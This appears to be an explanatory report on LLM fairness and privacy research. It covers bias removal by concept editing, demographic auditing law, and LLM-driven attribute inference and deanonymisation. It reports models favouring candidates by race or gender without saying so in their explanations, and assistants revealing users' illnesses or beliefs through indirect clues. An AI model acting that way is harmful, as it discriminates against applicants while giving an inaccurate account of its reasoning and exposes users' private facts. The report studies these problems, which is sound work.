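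Karvonen and Marks (2025) turned to this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* after finding that instructions against bias were unreliable. They told models not to discriminate and asked them whether to interview candidates whose CVs differed only in signs of race or gender. With short, simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero. When the prompts included realistic details, such as the employer's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when the details were about Meta.

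Across the experiments, gaps in interview rates reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Asking models for written reasoning eliminated the gap in one test, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni group to anonymous CVs, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' explanations, even for 63 CVs where changing the candidate's apparent race or gender reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision.

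The researchers' remedy, *affine concept editing*, relies on how language models represent text. At each layer, a model turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called activations. A concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so a text's position along that direction indicates which gender the model associates with it. The edit has four steps:

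1. Run the model on texts about two groups, such as Black and white candidates, and average the activations for each.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by how much it normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction, u.
3. Find where each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. When the model reads a new CV, move its activations v along u to the midpoint:

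v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the position of v along u. Suppose there are only two activations, u is (0.6, 0.8), and the groups' averages lie at 2 and 4, so b is 3. A CV with activations (5, 1) lies at 5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 3.8, which is 0.8 more than b. Subtracting 0.8 times u gives (4.52, 0.36), which lies at 3. After the edit, every CV has the same position on the race direction, much as every borrower has the same entry for sex under train-then-mask. The edit leaves differences in all other directions unchanged.

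Karvonen and Marks applied this to race and gender at every token and layer of four open-weight models. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always fell below 2.5. The edit also reduced the gap between colleges, even though the researchers had calculated the race direction from other texts. This suggests the models had been responding at least partly to race, not only to something like a college's prestige.

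The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder edit that moved every text to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Where there was no bias to correct, the original edit changed the share of candidates accepted by at most 1.8 points.

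The method needs access to a model's internals, so an employer using a closed commercial model would have to rely on the developer to apply it. The experiments also covered only two racial groups and two genders, and mostly left out job descriptions, which real screening would include.

### Does removal survive new data?

Karvonen and Marks found their directions using artificial scenarios, and the edit transferred to real CVs. They report that an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan to erase race from two smaller models cut bias by only about half and transferred poorly between prompt formats.

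A small gap in one set of tests also doesn't prove that the information is gone. Kim and colleagues could still recover race from X-rays after removing its linear traces. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) shows that earlier methods designed to remove more complex patterns leave traces too. After those methods processed a collection of short biographies, a classifier could still separate men from women within each profession.

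Obliviator repeatedly looks for smooth functions of the representation that reveal the attribute, then changes the representation so that they no longer work, while trying to preserve the information needed for the task. It largely merged the representations of men's and women's biographies. Removing more of the attribute still tends to make the representation less useful, but the loss was smaller with more capable language models, which separate concepts more cleanly.

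Partly removing a sensitive attribute from a model's representations can still narrow gaps in its errors between groups. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, removed linear traces of age, race and sex from the representations of two chest X-ray networks, RAD-DINO and BiomedCLIP. A flexible classifier could still recover sex from RAD-DINO's edited representations with an AUC of 0.994. Before the edit, both networks wrongly classed ill patients as healthy more often among those under 40 than in the largest age group. The edit reduced this underdiagnosis gap from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points in BiomedCLIP and from 13.6 to 10.1 in RAD-DINO. Overall diagnostic AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.02.

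The improvement wasn't uniform. In BiomedCLIP, patients aged 80 and over were underdiagnosed slightly less often than the largest group before the edit and slightly more often after it. The researchers also fitted the edit to all the patients, including the test set, so the experiment doesn't show that the edit would work at another hospital.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* describes a much larger test of that question. The researchers trained thousands of X-ray models at one hospital, using several methods to reduce reliance on demographic information. In one method, adversarial training, a second network learns to predict the attribute from the first network's representation, and the first is trained to make those predictions fail. On new patients from the same hospital, such methods could close large gaps between groups with little loss of AUC, although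 the fairer models' predictions were often less evenly calibrated across groups.

The fairness often didn't carry over to X-rays from elsewhere. The researchers compared gaps at the original hospital with gaps on outside data for 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute. In five, models with smaller gaps at the original hospital tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more, smaller gaps there only weakly predicted smaller gaps elsewhere. One model, trained at a different hospital, had almost no gap between men and women there. On new data, its rate of classing ill people as healthy rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men.

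Of the strategies tested, removing demographic information still worked best. Across 42 tests outside the original hospital, picking the model whose representation contained the least demographic information led to smaller gaps, on average, than picking the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Adversarial training also transferred better than the other methods.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows why removing all information about group membership from a model's representation can backfire. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another have a disease. If the representation contains no trace of group membership, the model must flag the same share of each group. Its error rates in the two groups must then add up to at least 20 percentage points, the difference between 30% and 10%, however good its other information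 is.

They compared complete removal with a narrower kind that makes the groups indistinguishable only among people with the same recorded outcome. It hides whether a patient with the disease is a man or a woman, for example, but lets the model reflect the fact that more men have it. These are the results on a Dutch dataset, after the researchers had enlarged the difference between the groups by deleting half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer:

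| Method | AUC for recovering the attribute | Gap in error rates | AUC for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Complete removal | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Removal within each outcome | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.89 |

Complete removal hid the attribute almost perfectly, but it created a large gap in errors and made the model much less accurate. The narrower method reduced the gap slightly with almost no loss of accuracy.

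On chest X-rays, by contrast, even attempting complete removal halved the error gap for one diagnosis, from 0.10 to 0.05, and lowered AUC by only 0.01. Sex remained partly recoverable, with an AUC of 0.62. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier methods also helped because they failed to remove everything. That would reconcile their results with the hospital study, since X-ray networks seem to encode far more about patients' demographics than diagnosis requires. Developers can safely remove some of the excess, but the demographic information that reflects real differences in disease is useful.

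The narrower method should also work better when a disease becomes more common in one group. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data in which both groups had the same share of positive cases, then tested them as the shares diverged. With complete removal, the selection gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With removal within each outcome, the gap in error rates stayed at 0.05 or below. The expected benefit depends on data from patients with the disease looking the same as before, which may not hold at a hospital with different scanners. Label bias would also undermine it, for example if doctors had missed the disease more often in women.

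## Does the law require blindness, and can a blind system be audited?

US law forbids lenders to consider race or sex and, outside mortgages, generally forbids them to ask about either. EU law bans some uses of data on sex and puts much tighter limits on recording ethnicity, religion or health. Methods such as train-then-mask require a record of the attribute, as does any check for a gap between groups. A lender may therefore be unable to measure a gap that it is liable for under another law.

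### Forbidden to ask, or required to

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, the detailed rules under the 1974 credit law. If a lender asks about race or sex under one of the exceptions, it can't hold a refusal to answer against the applicant, according to the FDIC manual.

Regulation B doesn't require complete blindness. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, as long as it doesn't count old age against anyone. The regulation also bans one proxy. A lender may consider whether an applicant's home has a telephone, but not whether the listing is in the applicant's name, presumably because many couples were listed under the husband's name.

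For certain home loans, by contrast, a CFPB (2017) rule requires lenders to collect information on race and sex, and requires many to report it to the government. They still can't use it in the decision. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, cites a New York finding that lenders turned down mortgage applicants of colour more often than white applicants, even after accounting for credit score, income and loan size. That comparison needs records of race, which Coots and colleagues didn't have for personal loans.

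In 2010 Congress ordered lenders to collect similar data on small-business loans, but the CFPB doesn't require them to comply until 1 January 2028. A May 2026 rule also dropped loan prices and reasons for denial from the data they must report, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. An auditor will be able to see whether lenders reject one group more often, but not why, or whether that group's approved applicants pay more.

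### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Disparate-impact liability can hold a lender responsible for unequal outcomes it never intended, which gives the lender a strong reason to measure them. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. A year later the CFPB changed Regulation B. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by NCLC, a consumer-law group that opposes the change, links it to the order.

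The CFPB's rule of 22 April 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and says that the credit law doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* describes this as a first in the regulation's nearly 50-year history. The bureau adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and the rule took effect on 21 July.

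The same CFPB rule restricts special purpose credit programmes, which offer credit to groups that have had trouble getting it. Lenders can no longer define these programmes by race, colour, national origin or sex. The rule therefore pushes lenders towards blindness by removing an exception that let them consider race and by weakening their reason to look at results.

On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to overturn the rule. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

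Even if the rule survives, lenders will have reasons to measure gaps. Deliberate discrimination remains illegal, and an auditor needs some information about race to confirm whether a bank is hiding it behind a proxy such as postcode. Mortgage lenders must also follow the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that act in *Inclusive Communities* (2015).

New Jersey has moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. In December 2025 its civil rights division adopted a rule on disparate impact in employment, housing, lending and other areas. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that the lenders' trade group sued in September 2026. According to the suit, the rule would let a person challenging a lender rely on national, state or census figures instead of data on that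 lender's own applicants, without having to show that the disparity was large. That would allow a case when nobody has recorded applicants' race, but census figures are weak evidence about a lender whose applicants differ from the general population.

The association argues that the surest way to avoid liability would be to consider race, which federal law forbids. That is a serious problem if a lender can close a gap only by treating applicants of different races differently. It is less serious if the lender can switch to an equally accurate blind model with a smaller gap, since no applicant's race would then enter the decision. But the lender would need data on race to compare the models, and the association could reply that choosing a model for its racial results is itself race-conscious. No judge had ruled when Romero reported on the case.

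### Europe: a ban on use and a limit on records

In March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that insurers couldn't charge men and women different prices. EU law already required equal prices but let countries exempt insurers that had accurate statistics showing that sex affected risk. A Belgian consumer group, Test-Achats, challenged the exemption. The court struck it down from 21 December 2012, reasoning that an exemption with no end date defeated the purpose of the law. Since then, an insurer can't charge young men more for being men, even if they have more accidents.

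The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling let insurers keep using factors that are correlated with sex, such as engine size, if they affect risk in their own right. But omitted variable bias can bring back part of the difference. Suppose a powerful engine adds €40 a year to a driver's expected claims and being a man adds €100. Men are 70% of drivers with powerful engines and 45% of other drivers. If the insurer recalculates its prices without sex, the charge for a powerful engine becomes:

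€40 + €100 × (0.70 − 0.45) = €65

The extra €25 arises because most people who own cars with powerful engines are men, not because of the engines themselves, and women who own such cars pay it too. The guidelines let insurers keep recording sex for internal purposes, such as estimating total claims, so an insurer can at least measure this distortion.

A European company can check for a gap between men and women much more easily than for one between ethnic groups. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership. The ban also covers data about health and sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone, but not sex or age. The UK's version, *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*,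 keeps the same list. Because the ban covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, it could also apply to guessing ethnicity from surnames.

One exception is explicit consent for a specified purpose. But applicants may worry about how a lender or employer will use the information, and those who consent may differ from those who don't.

The EU's AI Act adds an exception for finding and correcting bias. The original 2024 law gave this permission only to providers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI for hiring and credit scoring. The Commission proposed widening it in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did so the following July. The new artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data "to the extent strictly necessary" for this purpose. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI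 has been published* lists further conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough.
- Technical limits restrict any re-use of the data.
- The provider protects the data with state-of-the-art security.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias.

The amendment also extends the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

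The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, but the duties for high-risk systems start later. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. Until December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules don't require a company selling a hiring model to look for bias, though it may already collect ethnicity data to do so.

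The deletion condition protects privacy but makes repeated checks difficult. Amsterdam's reweighted welfare model looked fair on stored data but not in the live trial. A company that deleted its ethnicity data after testing on stored data would have to collect more to discover that its model was unfair in live use.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

Auditors who have no record of race often estimate it. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the racial breakdown of people who share the applicant's surname, then updates it using the applicant's address.

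Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone is either Black or white, and that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black. The applicant lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 3 in every 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in every 10,000 of its white residents. The address triples the odds that the applicant is Black from 40:60 to 120:60, or a 67% chance. This assumes that, within each racial group, people with different surnames are equally likely to live there.

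The auditor can then label this applicant Black or count them as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a white one. Labelling, which seems simpler, can give a badly wrong answer even when most of the labels are right. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) prove this with a counterexample in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*. They call it a folklore result, one that researchers already assumed was true, and say they couldn't find a published proof.

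In their example, a lender scores 100 people from each of two groups, A and B. It guesses that everyone with a score below 50 belongs to A and everyone else to B. To even out the groups, it adds 30 points to the score of everyone it labelled A and subtracts 20 from the score of everyone it labelled B. It then approves anyone with more than 55 points.

| Original score | Guessed group | Really in A | Really in B | Adjusted score | Decision |
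|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | A | 40 | 0 | 30–55 | Rejected |
| 25–50 | A | 40 | 0 | 55–80 | Approved |
| 50–75 | B | 0 | 60 | 30–55 | Rejected |
| 75–100 | B | 20 | 40 | 55–80 | Approved |

The lender has guessed the group correctly for 180 of the 200 people. The other 20 are members of A with high scores, whom it labelled B. It approves 40 of the 80 people labelled A and 60 of the 120 labelled B, so in an audit by label the approval rate is 50% in both groups. The lender actually approves 60% of A and 40% of B, but the audit counts the approvals of the 20 mislabelled people under B.

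A fairness correction designed for people's real groups can also fail when it uses guessed ones. In a second example from Generali Lince and colleagues, a correction that would give both groups the same spread of scores with real groups puts 25% of one group and 50% of the other in the top half of the range with guessed ones. Their method uses the estimated probability of group membership instead of a label, and in a simulation it aligned the groups' scores when the label-based correction didn't.

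### When an estimate is good enough

In the example with 200 people, probabilities would have given the right answer. A third of the people with scores above 75 belong to A, so the auditor would count each of them as a third of a member of A. That makes 40 + 60 × 1/3 = 60 approvals out of 100 for A, and 40 out of 100 for B. More generally, according to *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2022), probabilities give an unbiased estimate of the gap in approval rates if they are correct and calculated from the same inputs as the decision.

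An audit based on surnames and addresses doesn't meet that condition, because lenders also use income, debts and other information. Suppose 100 applicants share a surname and a neighbourhood, and half are Black and half white. The lender approves 20 of the Black applicants and 30 of the white ones. The auditor counts every applicant as half Black and half white, and finds a 50% approval rate for both groups, when the real rates are 40% for Black applicants and 60% for white applicants. If Black applicants had done better than white applicants with the same surname and neighbourhood, the method would hide that too, and could overstate a gap elsewhere in the data.

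Error rates are harder to audit than approval rates. Diana and colleagues show that correct probabilities of group membership are enough to audit error rates if, among people with the same inputs, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. But when that is true, removing the attribute doesn't make predictions worse.

In the invented table of 200 borrowers, women are 60% of the 100 borrowers with short histories, so an auditor who sees only credit history counts each of these borrowers as 0.6 of a woman. Twelve of the 100 defaulted, which gives an estimated default rate of 12% for women with short histories. The blind model also predicts 12%, so it appears perfectly calibrated for these women, although their real default rate is 10%. The audit misses the model's error because both use the average for men and women combined.

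Diana and colleagues' solution is for someone who does have the real data to build a better estimate for those who don't. They write a group's error rate as:

error rate = sum of (membership × mistake) / sum of membership

Here "mistake" is 1 if the model was wrong about a person and 0 if it was right. Membership is also 1 or 0 in real data, but when the record is missing, an estimated number takes its place. The builder adjusts these estimates until the formula gives nearly the same answer as it would with real data, for every model the lender might choose. If the answer for each group is always within 1 percentage point of the real one, a model with no measured gap can't have a real gap of more than 2 points.

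Such an estimate doesn't have to identify anyone. If half of all applicants were women and a lender's models always made mistakes equally often for both sexes, counting every applicant as half a woman would pass the test. A suitable estimate is therefore easier to build than an accurate guess of each person's sex. But the builder needs real group membership and outcomes for similar people, and the guarantee covers only the kinds of model and prediction task the builder prepared for. An estimate built on one lender's customers may fail on another's, and detecting that failure requires real data.

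### Keeping the attribute away from the decision

A company that collects the real attribute can keep it away from the people and software making decisions. The simplest way is a separate audit file, where a lender stores race and sex under an application number. Underwriting staff have no access to the file, and a small audit team can match it to past decisions. The exception in Regulation B for lenders testing their own compliance may allow this kind of arrangement. Applicants still have to trust the lender to keep the file from its underwriters, because the same company holds the data and makes the decisions.

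A trusted third party reduces that dependence. Applicants give it their details, the lender sends it the decisions, and it returns only the approval rate for each group. The third party can also test several blind models and report which has the smallest gap between groups. Diana and colleagues mention a proposal of this kind by Veale and Binns, and another by Kilbertus and colleagues in which people keep their own data and share it only in encrypted form.

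Cryptography can produce the totals without anyone seeing an individual answer. Suppose each applicant's answer is 1 if they are Black and 0 if they aren't. The applicant's device splits the answer into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, such as 734 and −733 for a 1. It sends one to the lender and the other to an auditor. Each adds up its numbers for approved applicants, and the sum of their two totals is the number of Black applicants approved. Neither can learn anyone's answer unless they combine their records.

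Totals can still reveal an individual's race. If an auditor publishes the number of Black applicants approved so far on Monday, and again on Tuesday after one more approval, comparing the two totals shows whether that person is Black. To prevent this, the auditor can refuse to report on small groups or add a little random noise to each total, but this makes the results less precise for the smallest minorities.

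The privacy objection is that none of these arrangements is as safe as never collecting the data. A thief may steal the audit file, or a future manager or government may use it for something else. Some people also hide their gender when applying for jobs in fields dominated by the other sex because they fear discrimination, according to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*. In January 2026, Europe's data protection authorities raised related concerns about the AI Act amendment. Mondaq reports that they supported making the Act easier to apply, but not if that weakened protection for personal data. They wanted the use of sensitive data for bias detection to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review.

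The objection to collecting data on ethnicity or religion is strongest when the data covers everyone and is kept indefinitely. It is weaker for a limited audit, because a company that doesn't ask for this data may still end up holding it. For example, a lender that estimates race from surnames creates a sensitive record without asking anyone, and some of its estimates will be wrong.

An audit also doesn't need data on everyone. If about half of applicants get a loan, random samples of 1,000 people from each of two groups will usually measure the gap in approval rates to within about 4 percentage points, so a lender with 80,000 customers could leave most of them out. But the samples are reliable only if most people asked are willing to answer. In the hiring records that Bommasani and colleagues studied, most applicants didn't state their race. If people who expect discrimination are the least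 likely to answer, the audit could miss the applicants whose data matters most.

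## Does withholding personal details from a language model protect privacy?

Someone who never mentions an illness to a chatbot can be sure the chatbot's provider won't leak the fact from its records. But a model may still be able to deduce the illness from other things the person has written.

Withholding personal details works best against leaks of stored data, which can happen when a provider's copy of a conversation gets out or when a model memorises part of it during training and repeats it to someone else. It helps much less against a stranger who uses a model to deduce facts about a person from what that person, or anyone else, has already put online. A person's own assistant can also give clues away in the messages it writes for them. How much withholding helps in that case depends largely on whether the user withholds the whole record or only the word that names the secret.

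### What the provider keeps

Most research on AI and privacy has been about stored data. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 papers from the previous decade. About 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection for chats. The rest covered other risks, including models deducing personal details and assistants handling them carelessly.

They also compared providers' policies as of September 2025. Anthropic had just begun keeping conversations for up to five years unless users opted out of having them used for training, in which case it kept them for 30 days. Rating a single answer with a thumbs up or down could extend retention to ten years. ChatGPT's "Temporary Chat" still stored conversations for up to 30 days.

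Deleting a conversation protects privacy less than never having had it. In 2025 a US court hearing the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve consumers' chats, including deleted ones, although those users had no part in the case. Public links also exposed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Details that users had left out of their chats could not be preserved or exposed in these ways. Leaving out only a name protects less, because a leaked chat that mentions a small employer and a rare illness may still identify its author.

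### Deducing facts from ordinary posts

*Attribute inference* means deducing an undisclosed personal fact from someone's text, images or behaviour. Robin Staab and colleagues first demonstrated this at scale with language models in *Beyond Memorization* (2024). They gave models real Reddit users' comments and asked for facts such as age, location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of paying people to do the same work. Human readers had supplied the answers that counted as correct, so the result shows that models could match a careful person, but not that they could detect things no person could.

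Developers can't easily prevent language models from inferring personal details. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, point out that requests for these inferences look harmless, so they don't trigger refusals the way a question about bombs does. The inferences also rely on ordinary reasoning, which a developer can't remove without making the model less useful.

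How accurately a model guesses personal attributes depends on the text and the attribute. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a model given Reddit-style posts guessed correctly 65% of the time across eight attributes. It was right about gender 89% of the time, location 59% and age 50%. The gender figure is the least impressive because random guessing would be right about half the time. Results from Neplenbroek and colleagues suggest that everyday chatbot conversations reveal less.

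But a stranger can find details that a person has withheld by searching other sources. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an agent that compiles a dossier on someone from sources that anyone can query online. On intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and locations, AI agents matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. The volunteers rated their dossiers as highly accurate, and their median estimate was that one would take a person 30 hours to compile. One volunteer was surprised that the agent had identified their father, because neither of them had ever written publicly about being related. The agent worked out another volunteer's home address from a clue, though the volunteer thought the address wasn't recorded anywhere on the internet.

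### Putting a name to an anonymous account

People who want to write openly about their health or employer often use a pseudonym. Researchers have known for decades that this can fail to hide their identity. Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, date of birth and gender are enough to single out 87% of the US population, and Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film-review profiles. Those methods needed either data already organized in tables or a lot of manual work.

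Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used language models to do the same with ordinary prose. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for each owner's account among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. A model had first removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the accounts, so this was in effect a test of redaction. When the researchers set the system so that about 99% of the matches it named were correct, it found 45.1% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for a version of the Netflix method.

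Those results probably overstate the danger to a careful person. The researchers could check the answers only because the forum users had publicly linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, which suggests they weren't trying to hide. Every LinkedIn profile also had a matching forum account. If most of the people someone searched for had no forum account, more of the proposed matches would be wrong.

In another test, the researchers split each Reddit user's film discussions into two profiles and tried to match them. When set so that 90% of its matches were correct, the system matched 3.1% of users whose profiles shared one film and 48.1% of those whose profiles shared ten or more. As with the five clues to religion, details that reveal little individually can identify someone when combined.

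The researchers also tested interviews that had actually been redacted. Anthropic had published these conversations with scientists about how they use AI after removing some identifying details. The researchers ran an agent with web access on 33 of them and concluded that it had correctly identified nine of the scientists. It also named two scientists whose published work didn't fit the transcripts. Nobody could confirm the matches for certain, but a scientist's description of their past research is hard to anonymise because the research is published under their name.

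Some models no longer need to search the web to identify an anonymous writer. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single pieces of writing, with no web access and no list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so the model can't have memorised the answers. It also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and was right 87% of the time when it put its confidence at 25% or more, so a snooper can tell which answers to take seriously.

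The method works on people whose other writing is in the model's training data. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by people who hadn't posted there. The researchers also had it rate its familiarity with each peer reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It identified who wrote 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3, but none of those by people it rated 0.

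Someone who posts occasionally is still fairly unlikely to be recognised this way, though a system that searches and compares accounts might identify them. It is too late for a prolific writer to withhold much, since deleting old posts doesn't remove them from models already trained on them.

### When a person's own assistant gives clues away

An assistant that books travel and answers email needs some personal details about its user. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested what such assistants reveal to the people they write to. If an assistant asks a hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, the hotel staff may infer that the guest has diabetes, even though the message never mentions it.

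The researchers invented ten users, each with a memory of 27 ordinary facts. They added three records to each memory that pointed to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or financial distress. The assistant then had to reply to a routine message, such as one about a conference hotel or a company dinner. The privacy scores count only tasks that the assistant could complete without acting on the sensitive records, so any reply that revealed the sensitive fact did so unnecessarily.

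They measured two kinds of leak. *Direct disclosure* means that the reply contained a word for the sensitive fact, such as "diabetic". To measure *inferential leakage*, they gave only the incoming message and the reply to a second model, which had to guess the user's private attributes. This model might sometimes guess diabetes for no good reason, so the researchers repeated the test without the sensitive records and subtracted the result:

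inferential leakage = share of cases guessed with the records − share guessed without them

For example, if the second model guessed correctly in 30% of cases with the records and named the same fact in 4% of cases without them, inferential leakage would be 26%. The assistants wrote five replies in each case, and the case counted as a leak if any of the five was revealing. The table uses the second model's top guess.

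| Assistant | Stated, ordinary instructions | Inferable, ordinary instructions | Stated, privacy instructions | Inferable, privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

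Across all five models and both sets of instructions, inferential leakage exceeded direct disclosure by an average of 16.8 percentage points. Inferential leakage includes replies that state the fact directly, so the difference is roughly the share of cases in which a reply revealed the fact only through clues.

Telling the assistant not to overshare and to include only what the recipient needed cut direct disclosure from 21.7% to 3.7% on average, but cut inferential leakage only from 37.9% to 21.2%. A company that checked its assistant's messages only for forbidden words would therefore overestimate how well the instructions worked.

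The risk from any one message is lower than the table suggests, because each figure describes the worst of five replies. For GPT-6.1 Sol with privacy instructions, 21% over five replies implies between about 4% and 21% for one, depending on whether the same cases leak every time. The second model was also looking for secrets, while most real recipients, such as hotel clerks, are not. However, an assistant may write to the same colleague many times, which gives it more chances to leak something.

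Huang and colleagues then changed how the assistant's memory recorded the sensitive fact. The original records were detailed, such as a tax record that named type 1 diabetes and listed insulin and glucose monitors. In one version the researchers removed the name of the condition and kept the details. In another they kept only a bare statement, such as "The person has type 1 diabetes." These are the results for GPT-6.1 Sol:

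| What the memory contains | Inferable, ordinary instructions | Inferable, privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed records, most naming the condition | 35.8% | 21.0% |
| Detailed records with the name removed | 30.3% | 20.6% |
| A bare statement of the condition | 30.0% | 14.0% |

With privacy instructions, removing the condition's name from the records made almost no difference to how much leaked, at least for this model. A bare statement of the condition led to less leakage than records that didn't name it. One likely reason is that an assistant told to be discreet can easily recognise "type 1 diabetes" as sensitive, while a list of medical supplies looks like practical information to pass on.

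Filtering the memory before the assistant starts writing is more promising. An assistant booking a hotel doesn't need the tax record, and it can't hint at the record's contents if it never receives them. Huang and colleagues suggest this filtering but didn't test it. They also note that an assistant can often meet a need discreetly, such as by asking whether the room has a fridge without mentioning medication.

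### Can people or models remove the clues?

A writer who wants to withhold a fact from a model that can infer it has to notice which details reveal it. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 US adults to read short texts and judge which of eight personal attributes a language model could infer from each. Participants spotted the attribute that the text revealed 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%. Only 21% noticed when a text revealed the writer's occupation.

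The researchers then told participants which attribute was exposed and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it. Participants succeeded 28% of the time, while ChatGPT succeeded 50% of the time with the same information and a simple prompt. Rescriber, a redaction tool that looks for explicit personal details, found something to change in 78% of the texts. In those texts, it hid the attribute 24% of the time when it replaced words with placeholders and 12% of the time when it replaced them with vaguer words.

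Many participants changed the wording but kept the clue that gave away the personal detail. In one text, a taxi driver said people respected "me driving them around more". A participant changed this to giving people rides, and the model still inferred the job. ChatGPT changed it to "interacting with them", and the model no longer did. The new wording has to be vague enough, though. When Rescriber replaced "my wife" with "a family member", the model inferred that the writer was probably married because they took travel photos with family.

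To find out which strategies worked, the researchers examined 124 of the rewrites.

| Strategy | Share of rewrites using it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 37% |
| Deleting words | 33% | 63% |
| Using more general terms | 19% | 67% |
| Adding ambiguity | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 10% | 58% |

The success rates are useful only for comparing strategies. Wang and colleagues deliberately picked about as many successful rewrites as failures, so every rate is higher than it would be among all participants. The participants also had the advantage of being told what they were revealing, which rarely happens in real life.

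Models can do the rewriting more thoroughly. A method that Staab and colleagues published in 2025 uses one model to infer personal facts from a text and another to rewrite the parts that revealed them. Shen and colleagues compared it with other methods, including their own, IntentAnony, which is designed to keep the details a writer needs to make their point. The usefulness score combines readability, accuracy, preserved meaning and word overlap with the original text, and the original text scores 1.

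| Method | Attributes guessed correctly | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 65% | 1.00 |
| Paraphrasing (DIPPER) | 61% | 0.63 |
| Masking explicit identifiers (Azure) | 41% | 0.83 |
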